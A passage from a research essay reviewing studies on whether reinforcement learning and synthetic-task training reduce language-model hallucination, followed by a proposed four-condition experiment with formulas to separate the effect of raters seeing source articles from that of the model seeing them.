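Some caution does spread between similar tasks. *TruthRL* rewarded its models only on CRAG questions, but when Llama answered without documents, its wrong answers also fell on the other three question sets. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, they fell from 53.9% to 18.9%. Caution can also spread too far. A model fine-tuned instead to imitate "I don't know" on questions beyond its knowledge abstained on 91% of a set of math word problems, and its accuracy there dropped from 83% to 2%. The model trained by reinforcement learning abstained on under 3%, and its accuracy improved slightly.

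In *Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks*, Jones, Palangi and colleagues (2023) tested whether training on a task that a simple program can check reduces hallucination on other tasks. They gave two 13-billion-parameter models a list of random names and asked for the first few that began with a certain letter. Any name not on the list was a hallucination. They trained the models to give the one correct answer, without using human preferences, and then tested them on answering search queries from web passages, summarizing meetings and writing clinical reports from doctor-patient conversations.

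The outcome depended on which part of the system Jones and colleagues trained. One method left the model unchanged and trained only an extension to its system message, the general instructions that precede every prompt. With some ordinary question-answering data mixed in, this reduced the average hallucination rate from 25.8% to 18.3% for one model, Orca, and from 35.9% to 33.4% for the other, Vicuna. Training all of Orca's parameters on the same data raised its rate to 31.5%, although that method did better on the name lists themselves. Jones and colleagues suspected that the fully trained model had learned accidental features of the task. For instance, correct name lists never contained line breaks, so a model could learn to avoid line breaks instead of invented names.

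Orca improved without leaving out much detail from the source. In the clinical reports, the number of medical terms and other entities that didn't appear in the conversation fell by 19%, while the number that did appear fell by only 1%. The experiment shows that training on easily checked closed-domain errors can reduce closed-domain errors that are hard to check. But the model had a source text in every task, so the experiment doesn't test whether it would invent fewer facts from memory.

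Rewarding checkable answers may make open-domain errors more common. Li and Ng compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, a version trained to reason by large-scale reinforcement learning. R1 did better on math, but its share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA was 45.2%, down from V3's 53.0%. They attributed such declines to rewarding only the final answer, which leaves false statements in the reasoning unpenalized.

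Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) used a more systematic design in *Where and What to Reward?*, but they haven't applied it to hallucination. They varied the prompts and the type of reward separately while keeping the training method fixed. Training on chat prompts with a preference-based reward model improved math almost as much as training on math problems with an answer checker (79.2% against 79.8% on one test). But the model trained with the answer checker gained far less in chat quality. The chat tests, however, measured which response a language model preferred, and a preferred response can contain invented facts.

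### An experiment that would separate the accounts

A decisive test would use human raters for all four rows of the access table. Researchers would start with one supervised model and a set of questions that make sense with or without a document, such as "When did the Harlow Street bridge open, and why did it close?" Each question would have an article containing the answer. They would then train four copies of the model, one for each combination of whether the model sees the article and whether the raters do. Pay, time limits, instructions and the drift penalty would be the same for all four.

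Independent checkers would judge the outputs without knowing which copy had made them, and would record abstentions and omissions separately. Let $e_{mr}$ be the share of claims that are wrong after training, where $m$ is 1 if the model had the article and 0 if not, and $r$ is the same for the raters. Let $e_m$ be the supervised model's share under the same access. The proportional fall is

$$F_{mr} = 1 - \frac{e_{mr}}{e_m}$$

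The average effects of giving the article to the raters and to the model are then

$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(F_{11}-F_{10}) + (F_{01}-F_{00})\big], \qquad K = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(F_{11}-F_{01}) + (F_{10}-F_{00})\big]$$

An ordinary comparison of closed-domain with open-domain tasks measures only $F_{11} - F_{00}$, which equals $V + K$, so a large difference could come from either $V$ or $K$. The verification-failure account requires $V$ to be large. If $V$ is close to zero and $K$ is large, closed-domain errors fall further than open-domain errors because the model has the article.

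If $V$ is small, raters may have ignored the article or forgiven the errors they found. A fifth copy, whose raters saw every unsupported claim marked, would help distinguish these explanations. The marks might make those raters think that accuracy matters, so this condition would tend to understate how much raters normally forgive.

The researchers would also need to separate the facts the model knew before training from those it didn't. A copy of the model without the article could give more right answers about known facts, but it can improve on unknown facts only by abstaining.

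Finally, the researchers would test every copy both with and without articles, regardless of how it was trained. If the copy trained with articles, and rated by people who could read them, also made up less when answering from memory, the raters' checks would have reduced errors they never had the chance to see. To reliably tell a 20% error rate from a 15% one, the checkers would need about 900 independent claims from each copy, and more in practice because claims in the same answer tend to be right or wrong together.
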